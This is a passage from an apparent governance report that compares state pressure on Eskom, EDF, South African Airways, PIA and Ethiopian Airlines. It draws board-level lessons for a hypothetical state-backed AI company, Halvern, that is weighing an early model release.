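A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo examined these events in *The Capture of Eskom*, part of its report on corruption under President Jacob Zuma. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), the commission found that the Gupta family, friends of Zuma's, had arranged the suspensions to install people of their choice. Brown appeared to have followed instructions from one of the family's associates about whom to suspend and who should take over. The commission considered the suspension of one executive, Matshela Koko, a ruse. He soon returned to work and denies wrongdoing.

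TechCentral reported that Eskom entered into irregular contracts worth 14.7 billion rand, mainly with businesses linked to the Guptas. According to Corruption Watch, Zondo wanted prosecutors to investigate Brown and most of the directors appointed in December 2014. Kahla notes in *State capture report* that Zondo also recommended recovering Eskom's losses from the directors on that board, except Norman Baloyi. These are a commission's findings and do not amount to convictions.

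The commission's main findings concern appointments, suspensions and contracts, and do not include a finding that a minister ordered Eskom's engineers to postpone maintenance. A government that wants no power cuts may not need to give such an order, because managers can see that the minister would prefer a postponed repair to a power cut.

Power cuts nearly stopped in late 2015 under Brian Molefe, the chief executive who replaced Matona, and availability recovered to about 78% in the year to March 2018. Mngomezulu, a politics professor, complained in *Zondo commission report on Eskom adds to the ANC's woes* that the commission had not explained this. Weak demand and newly built units helped, but they don't explain why the older units also seemed to improve. By the year to March 2023, availability had fallen to about 56%. Engineers whom the Treasury hired that year put much of the blame on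 Eskom's complicated management.

Political pressure continued after Zuma left office in 2018. In December 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa told the public that Eskom would not cut power before January 13. Eskom cut power on January 4, after a conveyor belt failed at one station and several other units broke down. Its chair resigned within a week. A later chief executive, André de Ruyter, shut more units for maintenance and accepted the power cuts that followed. In December 2022 the energy minister accused Eskom of "actively agitating for the overthrow of the state" by cutting power, and de Ruyter resigned the next week.

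Eskom cut power on more than 300 days in 2023. South Africa's central bank estimated that the cuts would take two percentage points off that year's growth, and the government agreed to take over up to 254 billion rand of the company's debt.

### EDF's reactor shutdowns

In 2021, the French state controlled EDF through an 84% stake. Europe was short of gas that autumn, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following February made the shortage much worse. France normally got around 70% of its electricity from EDF's 56 reactors, and the state wanted them running.

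On October 21, 2021, EDF told France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, that a routine ten-yearly inspection had found signs of damage in pipes at its Civaux 1 reactor. The pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which sends cooling water to the reactor after a leak. EDF had not yet inspected the same pipes at Civaux 2, so it shut that reactor ahead of schedule and found similar signs, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022).

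ANCCLI's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2022) shows in its timeline that the engineers first suspected metal fatigue from repeated heating and cooling. They then cut out pieces of pipe and found stress corrosion, which is cracking in metal that is both under strain and exposed to corrosive chemicals. Nobody had expected it there, so it could affect other reactors of the same design.

EDF shut two more reactors, at Chooz, on December 16 and 18, leaving all four of its most powerful reactors off as winter began. The regulator, ASN, did not have to order this. Its *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* called the decision appropriate, given EDF's "prime responsibility for safety".

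In February 2022 EDF gave ASN calculations showing that the pipes were still strong enough, and data suggesting that the cracks stopped growing before they went deep. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* records that the regulator asked for more analysis. EDF spent the first half of the year inspecting more reactors to learn which pipe layouts were most vulnerable. By late August, 32 of the 56 reactors were shut down, some for ordinary maintenance.

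The nuclear regulator, ASN, approved an inspection strategy on July 26, and EDF planned to examine every reactor by 2025, starting with the most vulnerable, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues*. ASN therefore didn't require EDF to shut every reactor at once, and EDF could keep the less vulnerable ones running until they were inspected.

The government publicly pushed for speed. In September the energy minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, announced that EDF had committed to restart all its reactors by winter, but about a dozen were still off in early January.

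ASN had been right to doubt the reassuring data. In March 2023 EDF disclosed a crack at Penly 1 up to 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. Workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, and EDF had not considered that pipe especially vulnerable.

Caution was expensive. EDF produced 279 terawatt-hours of nuclear power in 2022, down from 361 the year before. After the first shutdowns, Nuclear Engineering International had reported an estimate of 280 to 300. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years. EDF lost €17.9 billion, and private shareholders' share of that was almost €3 billion. Other problems contributed to the loss too, including the state's requirement that EDF sell cheap power to competitors.

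### Why EDF could wait

ASN's independence is probably the most important part of the explanation. It had been legally independent of the government since 2006. Its five commissioners served non-renewable six-year terms, so they had no reason to please ministers in the hope of reappointment. The president chose three of them, and the heads of the two chambers of parliament chose one each.

The regulator, ASN, could also shut down a reactor, and EDF knew it was willing to do so. In 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake could have breached a canal embankment and flooded the site. EDF thought a complete shutdown unnecessary, but it complied. An executive who hid the cracks at Civaux to please the government would have risked a scandal and a later order to shut the reactors anyway.

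Besides EDF's paperwork, ASN relied on technical support from a separate public institute, advice from a committee of experts on pressure equipment, and its own inspections, three at Civaux and one at Penly. In Korea, by contrast, people had been approving safety parts based on certificates that nobody checked with the laboratory.

It is harder to say how EDF would have behaved without ASN. The company had its own strong reasons for caution, since an accident at one reactor could have turned the public against all 56. France could also import power and persuade people to use less, and EDF could rely on the state to keep it solvent. A smaller company without a rich owner might have argued much harder to keep reactors with the same cracks running.

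The crisis did lead ASN to relax some rules. During the hot summer of 2022, it let several plants discharge warmer water into rivers so they could keep running. ASN published these decisions, which named the plants and set fixed end dates. The state got more electricity through a formal waiver of an environmental limit, while the inspections for cracks continued.

In the United States, Halvern has no regulator like ASN, and a safety committee that can halt a release is a weaker substitute. The company could still copy part of ASN's design by writing fixed, non-renewable terms for committee members into its charter.

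### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | KHNP | Eskom | EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pressure | The state wanted output and exports, but the reported charges include no order to accept failed parts | Ministers interfered in appointments and attacked power cuts; the commission's main findings include no order to postpone maintenance | A minister publicly promised restarts before winter, but EDF kept inspecting |
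| Corruption | Courts convicted dozens of people | The commission found a scheme to control the board and its contracts | It played no apparent part |
| A weak board | KHNP accepted test results that came through its suppliers | Directors suspended four executives after meeting the minister | The company shut reactors before the regulator told it to |
| Lack of money | KEPCO lost over 3 trillion won in both 2011 and 2012, but nothing links this to the forgeries | Low electricity prices and costly new stations left less for repairs | EDF made huge losses but could rely on the state |

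State pressure alone doesn't explain the differences. It was at least as strong in France in 2022 as in Korea ten years earlier, but EDF's reactors stayed shut. In the summer of 2013, Korea's new regulator took reactors offline even though the government badly needed electricity. The forged cable had gone unnoticed until someone tipped off the authorities, which suggests that Korea's trouble had more to do with who controlled the information than with how much the state wanted the electricity.

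Corruption explains much of what happened at KHNP. At Eskom it explains the suspensions and the contracts, but not the start of the decline. Availability had already fallen by about ten percentage points when the 2014 board took office, and the shortage of power stations stemmed from decisions ministers had made openly in the 1990s. The Guptas' influence may have made the later collapse worse by driving out capable managers and diverting money, but the timing doesn't show by how much.

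When the state controls a company's funding, financial limits are difficult to separate from state pressure. In South Africa, a public regulator limited Eskom's prices and the government decided how much capital it received. Officials who kept the company short of cash and then attacked it for power cuts were pressing it to run its plants too hard, whether or not they meant to. Similarly, a state that blocked Halvern's next share issue could leave it unable to afford eight more weeks of testing.

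The three cases also can't show that state ownership makes companies less safe, because inquiries and courts examined them only after something had gone badly wrong, or nearly had. Privately owned utilities have ignored engineers too, and no state controlled TEPCO when it put off its tsunami defences. But under state ownership, the people who demand output can often choose the board and influence the regulator, though in France the law kept them from controlling the regulator.

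### Warning signs from utilities

KHNP's directors could have asked who gave them their test results. After the scandal, the energy ministry required the company to get results directly from the laboratories. Halvern's outside evaluator should likewise report directly to the safety committee.

Directors can also have someone recheck a random sample of results at the source. About 1.3% of the documents from the 20 Korean reactors were forgeries. If a recheck always exposed a forgery, rechecking 100 documents would have had about a 72% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.987^100, using the unrounded forgery rate), and rechecking 300 about a 98% chance. Halvern could rerun a sample of its safety tests even more easily, because it has kept the model and the prompts.

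Directors can also judge a company's internal reporting by how it learns of its problems. In February 2012, months before the forged certificates were disclosed, KHNP's Kori 1 reactor lost all power for about 12 minutes during maintenance. The regulator heard of it more than a month later, according to KEPCO's *Form 20-F* (2014). South Korean media reported that the forgeries announced that November came to light only through an outsider, and the cable investigation began with an anonymous tip. After three such cases in little over a year, a director should have concluded that staff could not or would not report bad news upwards. Halvern's directors can ask how the company discovered its last ten safety failures. If customers or journalists found most of them, the internal reporting system isn't working.

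Eskom's growing maintenance backlog was visible for years. The comparison with AI is partial, because a model doesn't wear out with use as a boiler does. But attackers learn and share techniques, so a weakness that Halvern promises to fix after launch may become more dangerous every week. The board should see a list of postponed fixes with the date of each promise. One postponement may be sensible, but if a fix has missed three launches, probably no one is making sure it happens.

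Eskom's sudden recovery in 2015 should also have prompted questions. Directors seldom investigate good news. If the success rate of attacks on Halvern's model fell from 2% to zero in the week before a launch, the board should find out whether the safeguards had improved or someone had changed the test. A director could ask the original testers to repeat the attacks that had worked.

The clearest sign at Eskom was the removal of four executives at once, after the minister had met the board. This lesson applies fully to Halvern. If the ministry suggested that Halvern's head of safety and chief executive both step aside during a review of the company's delays, the directors should ask who had proposed the replacements and why the review couldn't take place with both of them still at work.

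A politician's public promise about a company's technical work is also a warning sign, as Ramaphosa's promise for Eskom and Pannier-Runacher's for EDF showed. Staff then know that an honest delay will embarrass someone powerful. If a minister announces Halvern's launch date, the chair should say on the same day that the board has not approved one.

A lack of spare capacity made every decision harder. ASN had warned in 2013 that France needed enough reserve to shut several reactors at once if they shared a serious defect, and it raised the need for safety margins again after the cracks appeared. This sign applies least to Halvern, because a hospital needs electricity every second but can usually manage for eight weeks without a new AI model. The state therefore has a weaker case for hurrying Halvern than it had for hurrying EDF. That case would strengthen if the army or the banks came to depend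 on a model that Halvern had promised by a fixed date, so the company should keep its previous model available and avoid contracts that leave no time for a failed test.

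## What happened at state-linked airlines

Critics have blamed political owners for trouble at state airlines in South Africa, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The three cases show how a powerful patron can mislead a director, and how an airline and its regulator can both know of a danger and fail to act on it. None is a proven case of a minister overruling an engineer.

### South African Airways and Dudu Myeni

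In 2015 South African Airways (SAA) was wholly state-owned, technically insolvent and dependent on government guarantees of its debts. Dudu Myeni chaired both its board and President Jacob Zuma's foundation. The court case against her concerned governance and money, not engineering, and no passenger died in an SAA crash while she was in charge.

In May 2020, in *Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse v Myeni*, Judge Ronel Tolmay barred Myeni from company directorships for life. A civic group and the South African Airways pilots' association had brought the case over two deals.

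Emirates offered South African Airways (SAA) a partnership with guaranteed revenue of about $100 million a year. By June 2015 the directors other than the chair, Dudu Myeni, supported a non-binding memorandum, and executives of both airlines were in Paris to sign it. SAA's acting chief executive, Nico Bezuidenhout, testified that Myeni phoned in the early hours and said President Zuma had instructed them not to sign. The finance chief heard the call on speakerphone and gave the same account. Myeni admitted stopping the signing but denied citing Zuma. Bezuidenhout didn't legally need her approval, but he was unwilling to defy a chair who invoked the president and had a history of punishing executives. SAA never concluded the deal.

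The other deal would have freed SAA from an order for ten Airbus aircraft that it couldn't afford. The board unanimously agreed in March 2015 to lease five different aircraft instead, and the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, gave final approval in September. Myeni then wrote to Airbus, without the board's authority, that an "African Aircraft Leasing Company" would join the deal, though no such company was in place. Nene rejected the change on December 3, and Zuma dismissed him six days later. A new finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, rejected it too. Treasury officials had to telephone Airbus themselves to get one more day, and on December 22 the board confirmed its March decision. A default could have led creditors to demand repayment of billions of rand in other debts.

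South African courts must ban a director for gross abuse of the position, wilful misconduct or gross negligence, normally for at least seven years. A poor business decision isn't enough. Tolmay found that Myeni had acted dishonestly and in bad faith, so South Africa's business judgment rule did not protect her. Being a non-executive did not reduce her duties, and she could not "hide behind" the board, because each director is individually responsible. Tolmay thought that government-appointed non-executives at state companies owe an even higher duty.

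The judge did not decide whether Zuma had given the instruction, because it would not have changed the result. Using the president's name could only have made the misconduct worse. A Halvern director who approved a release because a president asked would likewise gain little in court by proving the request.

Tolmay also criticised Myeni for ignoring "the shareholder's instructions". This gives little support to a minister who demands obedience from Halvern's directors, because the state was SAA's only shareholder and a public finance statute, which has no equivalent at Halvern, required the finance minister's approval for major deals. The remark is more useful as a warning that parts of a government can disagree. The finance minister wanted the Airbus deal signed and the transport minister supported the Emirates one, while the president allegedly wanted the Emirates deal stopped. A director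 who follows a patron may be defying the office entitled to act for the shareholder.

The Zondo commission found that Zuma had protected Myeni. It concluded that SAA kept her as chair "well beyond the point at which she should have been removed" (Phalaetsile, *Zondo Report*). Managers who resisted her and another director were "slowly but surely removed" (quoted in Daily Maverick, 2022). *The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury*, part of the commission's report, describes efforts by Zuma, Myeni and a minister to get Treasury approval for transactions against the country's interests.

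This protection did not help Myeni in court. Tolmay refused permission to appeal in December 2020 and confirmed that the ban applied at once, according to Business Day's *Dudu Myeni loses bid to appeal delinquent director finding* (2020). In February 2021, three High Court judges rejected a challenge to its enforcement (Daily Maverick, 2021). In April, the Supreme Court of Appeal found that an appeal against the ban had no reasonable prospect of success. *Supreme Court of Appeal deals a crushing blow to former SAA chair* (Brown, 2021) noted that a second application, about enforcement, was still pending, and that Myeni remained a director of at least three companies whose representatives a court officer could not find. She died in June 2024 while facing separate corruption charges, according to EWN's *Dudu Myeni a polarising figure was facing corruption charges* (2024).

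Cassim praised the judgment's strictness in *Declaring directors of state-owned entities delinquent*. Delaware's courts have no similar lifetime ban, although US securities regulators can ask a federal court to bar someone from running listed companies. The lawsuit began in 2017 and continued for years after Zuma left office in February 2018, so a case against a director can outlast a patron's time in power.

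When Myeni was asked whether SAA had the money to pay Airbus, she replied that the airline belonged to the government, which "wouldn't allow SAA to fail". A nominee at Halvern might likewise assume that the state would rescue the company after a disastrous release. Even if it did, it would have no obligation to rescue the investors who own the other 60%.

### The Karachi crash

Pakistan's government owned about 96% of Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) when one of the airline's aircraft approached Karachi much too high and too fast on May 22, 2020. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan's *Final Investigation Report* (2023), the crew disregarded air traffic control's instructions to turn away, raised the landing gear after lowering it, and hit the runway on the engines. They took off again, but both engines failed and the aircraft crashed near the airport. The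 crash killed 97 of the 99 people on board and, according to GBH's *Pakistan to ground 150 pilots for cheating to get licenses* (2020), a girl on the ground.

Both pilots held valid licences, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had forced them to fly. The findings about the airline are more troubling. In the previous year, the captain had continued several unstable approaches that he should have abandoned. PIA didn't notice, because it analysed the recorded data from fewer than 5% of its flights and had no dedicated analyst. Even if a captain made ten bad approaches, random checks of 5% of flights would have only about a 40% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

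Before the crash, PIA had been warned in writing about its safety management. Between June and September 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that the airline could not show it had put all the required parts of its safety system into effect. PIA agreed to fix this but missed the deadlines. After the crash, it assigned a dedicated analyst and began checking almost every flight, so cost is very unlikely to have been the reason it had not done this earlier. Halvern's list of postponed fixes should therefore include the cost of each, because delays to cheap fixes are the hardest to justify.

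In its annual audits, the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulated PIA, had also noticed the gap. The investigators called its oversight "ineffective in producing sufficient and timely improvement". The aviation ministry's most senior civil servant chaired the authority's board, so the government oversaw both the airline and its regulator. The authority also ran the airports and employed the air traffic controllers, one of whom saw sparks when the aircraft hit the runway but did not tell the crew.

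The government also controlled the investigation. The final report is dated April 2023, but The Friday Times' *PK8303* (2024) complained that the authorities held it back until the commotion around a general election in early 2024.

### The doubtful licences

A month after the crash, the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, announced that 262 of Pakistan's 860 active pilots had suspect licences. He alleged that other people had taken exams for them. Officials told GBH that some skilled pilots who lacked technical knowledge had paid bribes to arrange this.

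Khan's figures were unreliable from the start. The Express Tribune's *Govt bars 262 pilots from flying* gave a breakdown in which 121 pilots were suspected of cheating on one paper, 34 on all eight and the rest on two to seven, but these categories add up to 272 pilots, not 262.

Later counts differ but can largely be reconciled. Dawn's *68pc pilots cleared in scrutiny* reported that a review had cleared 180 pilots and that 82 faced suspension or cancellation. ThePrint reported 172 cleared, 50 cancelled and 32 suspended, which leaves eight others: two who had lost their licences earlier, three who had died and three whose cases were still open. Both counts have 82 pilots failing the review, and those eight probably explain the difference in the number cleared. The review confirmed a problem with just under a tenth of Pakistan's pilots, compared with the almost one-third on whom the minister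 had cast doubt.

A tenth is still an appalling figure for a licensing authority. The government dismissed five civil aviation officials, according to The National's *Pakistan says licences of most pilots working abroad are genuine*. The government had known about the problem for some time. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, Pakistan (2022) acknowledged that irregularities in the exams had come to light in 2018. DW's *How pilots acquire 'dubious' licenses in Pakistan* reported that the authorities had been investigating collusion between pilots and officials since late 2018.

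PIA also knew of some doubtful licences, because it had grounded more than a dozen pilots over them in early 2019. But about 150 of its 434 pilots were among the suspects when Khan made his announcement, according to The News International's *Pakistani pilots working in 10 countries have valid licences, says Aviation Division*. So the authorities let suspect pilots fly for about a year and a half, then accused many innocent ones before checking the list. Halvern could make both mistakes with a safety finding by keeping it from the board for months and then publishing it in a panic.

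### The European ban

EASA suspended PIA's permission to fly to the European Union on July 1, 2020. The crash investigators traced the suspension to PIA's failure to make the fixes it had promised after the 2019 audit. EASA was also worried about fake licences, which many people remember as the reason for the suspension.

ICAO had meanwhile told Pakistan to stop issuing new licences. Pakistan moved its pilot exams to a British provider, retrained inspectors and passed an ICAO audit in late 2021 with a score of 72.3%. It then argued that other countries should accept the result. EASA kept the suspension until November 2024, and Britain removed Pakistan from its list of banned countries in July 2025. Pakistan (2025) credited the recovery to experienced inspectors hired from the industry, stricter procedures and help from outside experts.

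Pakistan's own regulator had found PIA's weakness and failed to get it fixed. EASA could get results because PIA wanted to fly to Europe and Pakistan's government had no power over the agency. The European Commission could play a similar role for Halvern, since it takes no orders from a government outside the EU.

### The Ethiopian Airlines allegation

In October 2019, seven months after the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, the Associated Press reported a complaint by Yonas Yeshanew, who had been the state-owned airline's chief engineer and was seeking asylum in the United States. Yeshanew alleged that someone at the airline had accessed the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed. He said it was unclear what, if anything, had been changed. He also alleged a wider pattern of falsifying records and approving repairs that mechanics had done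 badly or not at all. Three other former employees supported his criticism of the airline's maintenance.

Ethiopian Airlines denied all this and described Yeshanew as a disgruntled former employee. It said it had secured the records and handed them to investigators. It added that a technician had tried to look at them, but that a review found nobody had altered any data.

No public inquiry appears to have confirmed or refuted the allegation. In their final report on the crash, in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the aircraft's flight-control software and a faulty sensor. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew, and the Americans attributed the sensor's failure to a probable bird strike. None of them blamed falsified records. But someone could still have opened the records, whatever caused the crash. The Ethiopian investigators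 also worked for the transport ministry of the state that owned the airline, so a clear answer would have had to come from someone else.

Halvern can cheaply avoid this kind of dispute by having an outside evaluator keep a copy of every safety test from the day it is run. Then nobody has to rely on the company's or a former employee's account of what the original contained.

### Whether ownership explains the difference

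Many state-owned airlines have excellent safety records. Qatar Airways and Etihad belong entirely to governments and have never had a fatal crash. Finnair, which is majority-owned by the Finnish state, last had one in 1963. No passenger has died in an Emirates crash, though a firefighter died after one in Dubai in 2016.

Pakistan's private and state-owned airlines can be compared under the same regulator. Two private airlines, Airblue in 2010 and Bhoja Air in 2012, had crashes that killed 279 people in total. State-owned PIA, a much larger airline than either, had two fatal crashes between 2010 and 2020, which killed 144 people on board. Four accidents are too few to show that private airlines were more dangerous, but they do not support the theory that PIA crashed because the state owned it.

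Safety can also change while ownership stays the same. China's three largest airlines remained under state control while the country went from a series of crashes in the 1990s to more than 11 years without a fatal airline crash, from 2010 to 2022. The government separated the airlines from the agency that regulated them in 2002, which may have helped, but the country was also getting much richer. Korean Air was privately owned throughout its worst years, which included a 1997 crash in Guam that killed 228 people. It brought in an American executive to run flight operations in 2000, and South Korea strengthened its regulator after the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in 2001. The airline then went two decades without a fatal crash. South Korea was not much richer in 2002 than in 1997, so better management and oversight probably explain most of the improvement.

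State-owned airlines in wealthy countries can also lack candour. In 1979, a plane belonging to state-owned Air New Zealand flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed the route's coordinates without telling the crew. After the crash, its chief executive told staff to destroy surplus documents. The judge who led the inquiry accused executives of "an orchestrated litany of lies", though higher courts held that he had not given them a fair chance to answer the charge.

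Statistical studies suggest that an airline's safety depends more on its country than on its owner. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated passengers' risk of death from 2008 to 2017 at about one in 33 million boardings in the safest group of countries and one in 1.2 million in the most dangerous. China was in the safest group, and Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle one, so state-owned airlines can clearly be safe. But Barnett compared countries, and no well-known study seems to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of income and regulation. Nancy Rose, an economist, found in 1990 that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, which suggests that a shortage of money is dangerous under any owner.

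National income and the quality of regulation therefore seem to explain more than ownership does. The two are hard to separate, because rich countries can afford good inspectors, but South Korea's recovery suggests that oversight matters even when income barely changes. It is less clear that a regulator must be formally independent. The chairman of Emirates heads Dubai's civil aviation authority, although a separate federal agency regulates the airline. Emirates also depends on foreign regulators, insurers and leasing companies, any of which can refuse to deal with an unsafe airline.

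So the ministry's 40% stake in Halvern is not a reason for the directors to assume it is wrong about the release. They should ask whether anyone outside the government could stop an unsafe release that the ministry wanted. If not, the board can create such a check, for example by giving the company's largest bank customers a contractual right to leave without penalty if it releases a model that has failed Halvern's own tests. The minister could still press for an early launch, but the board could then tell the minister exactly how much revenue it would put at risk.
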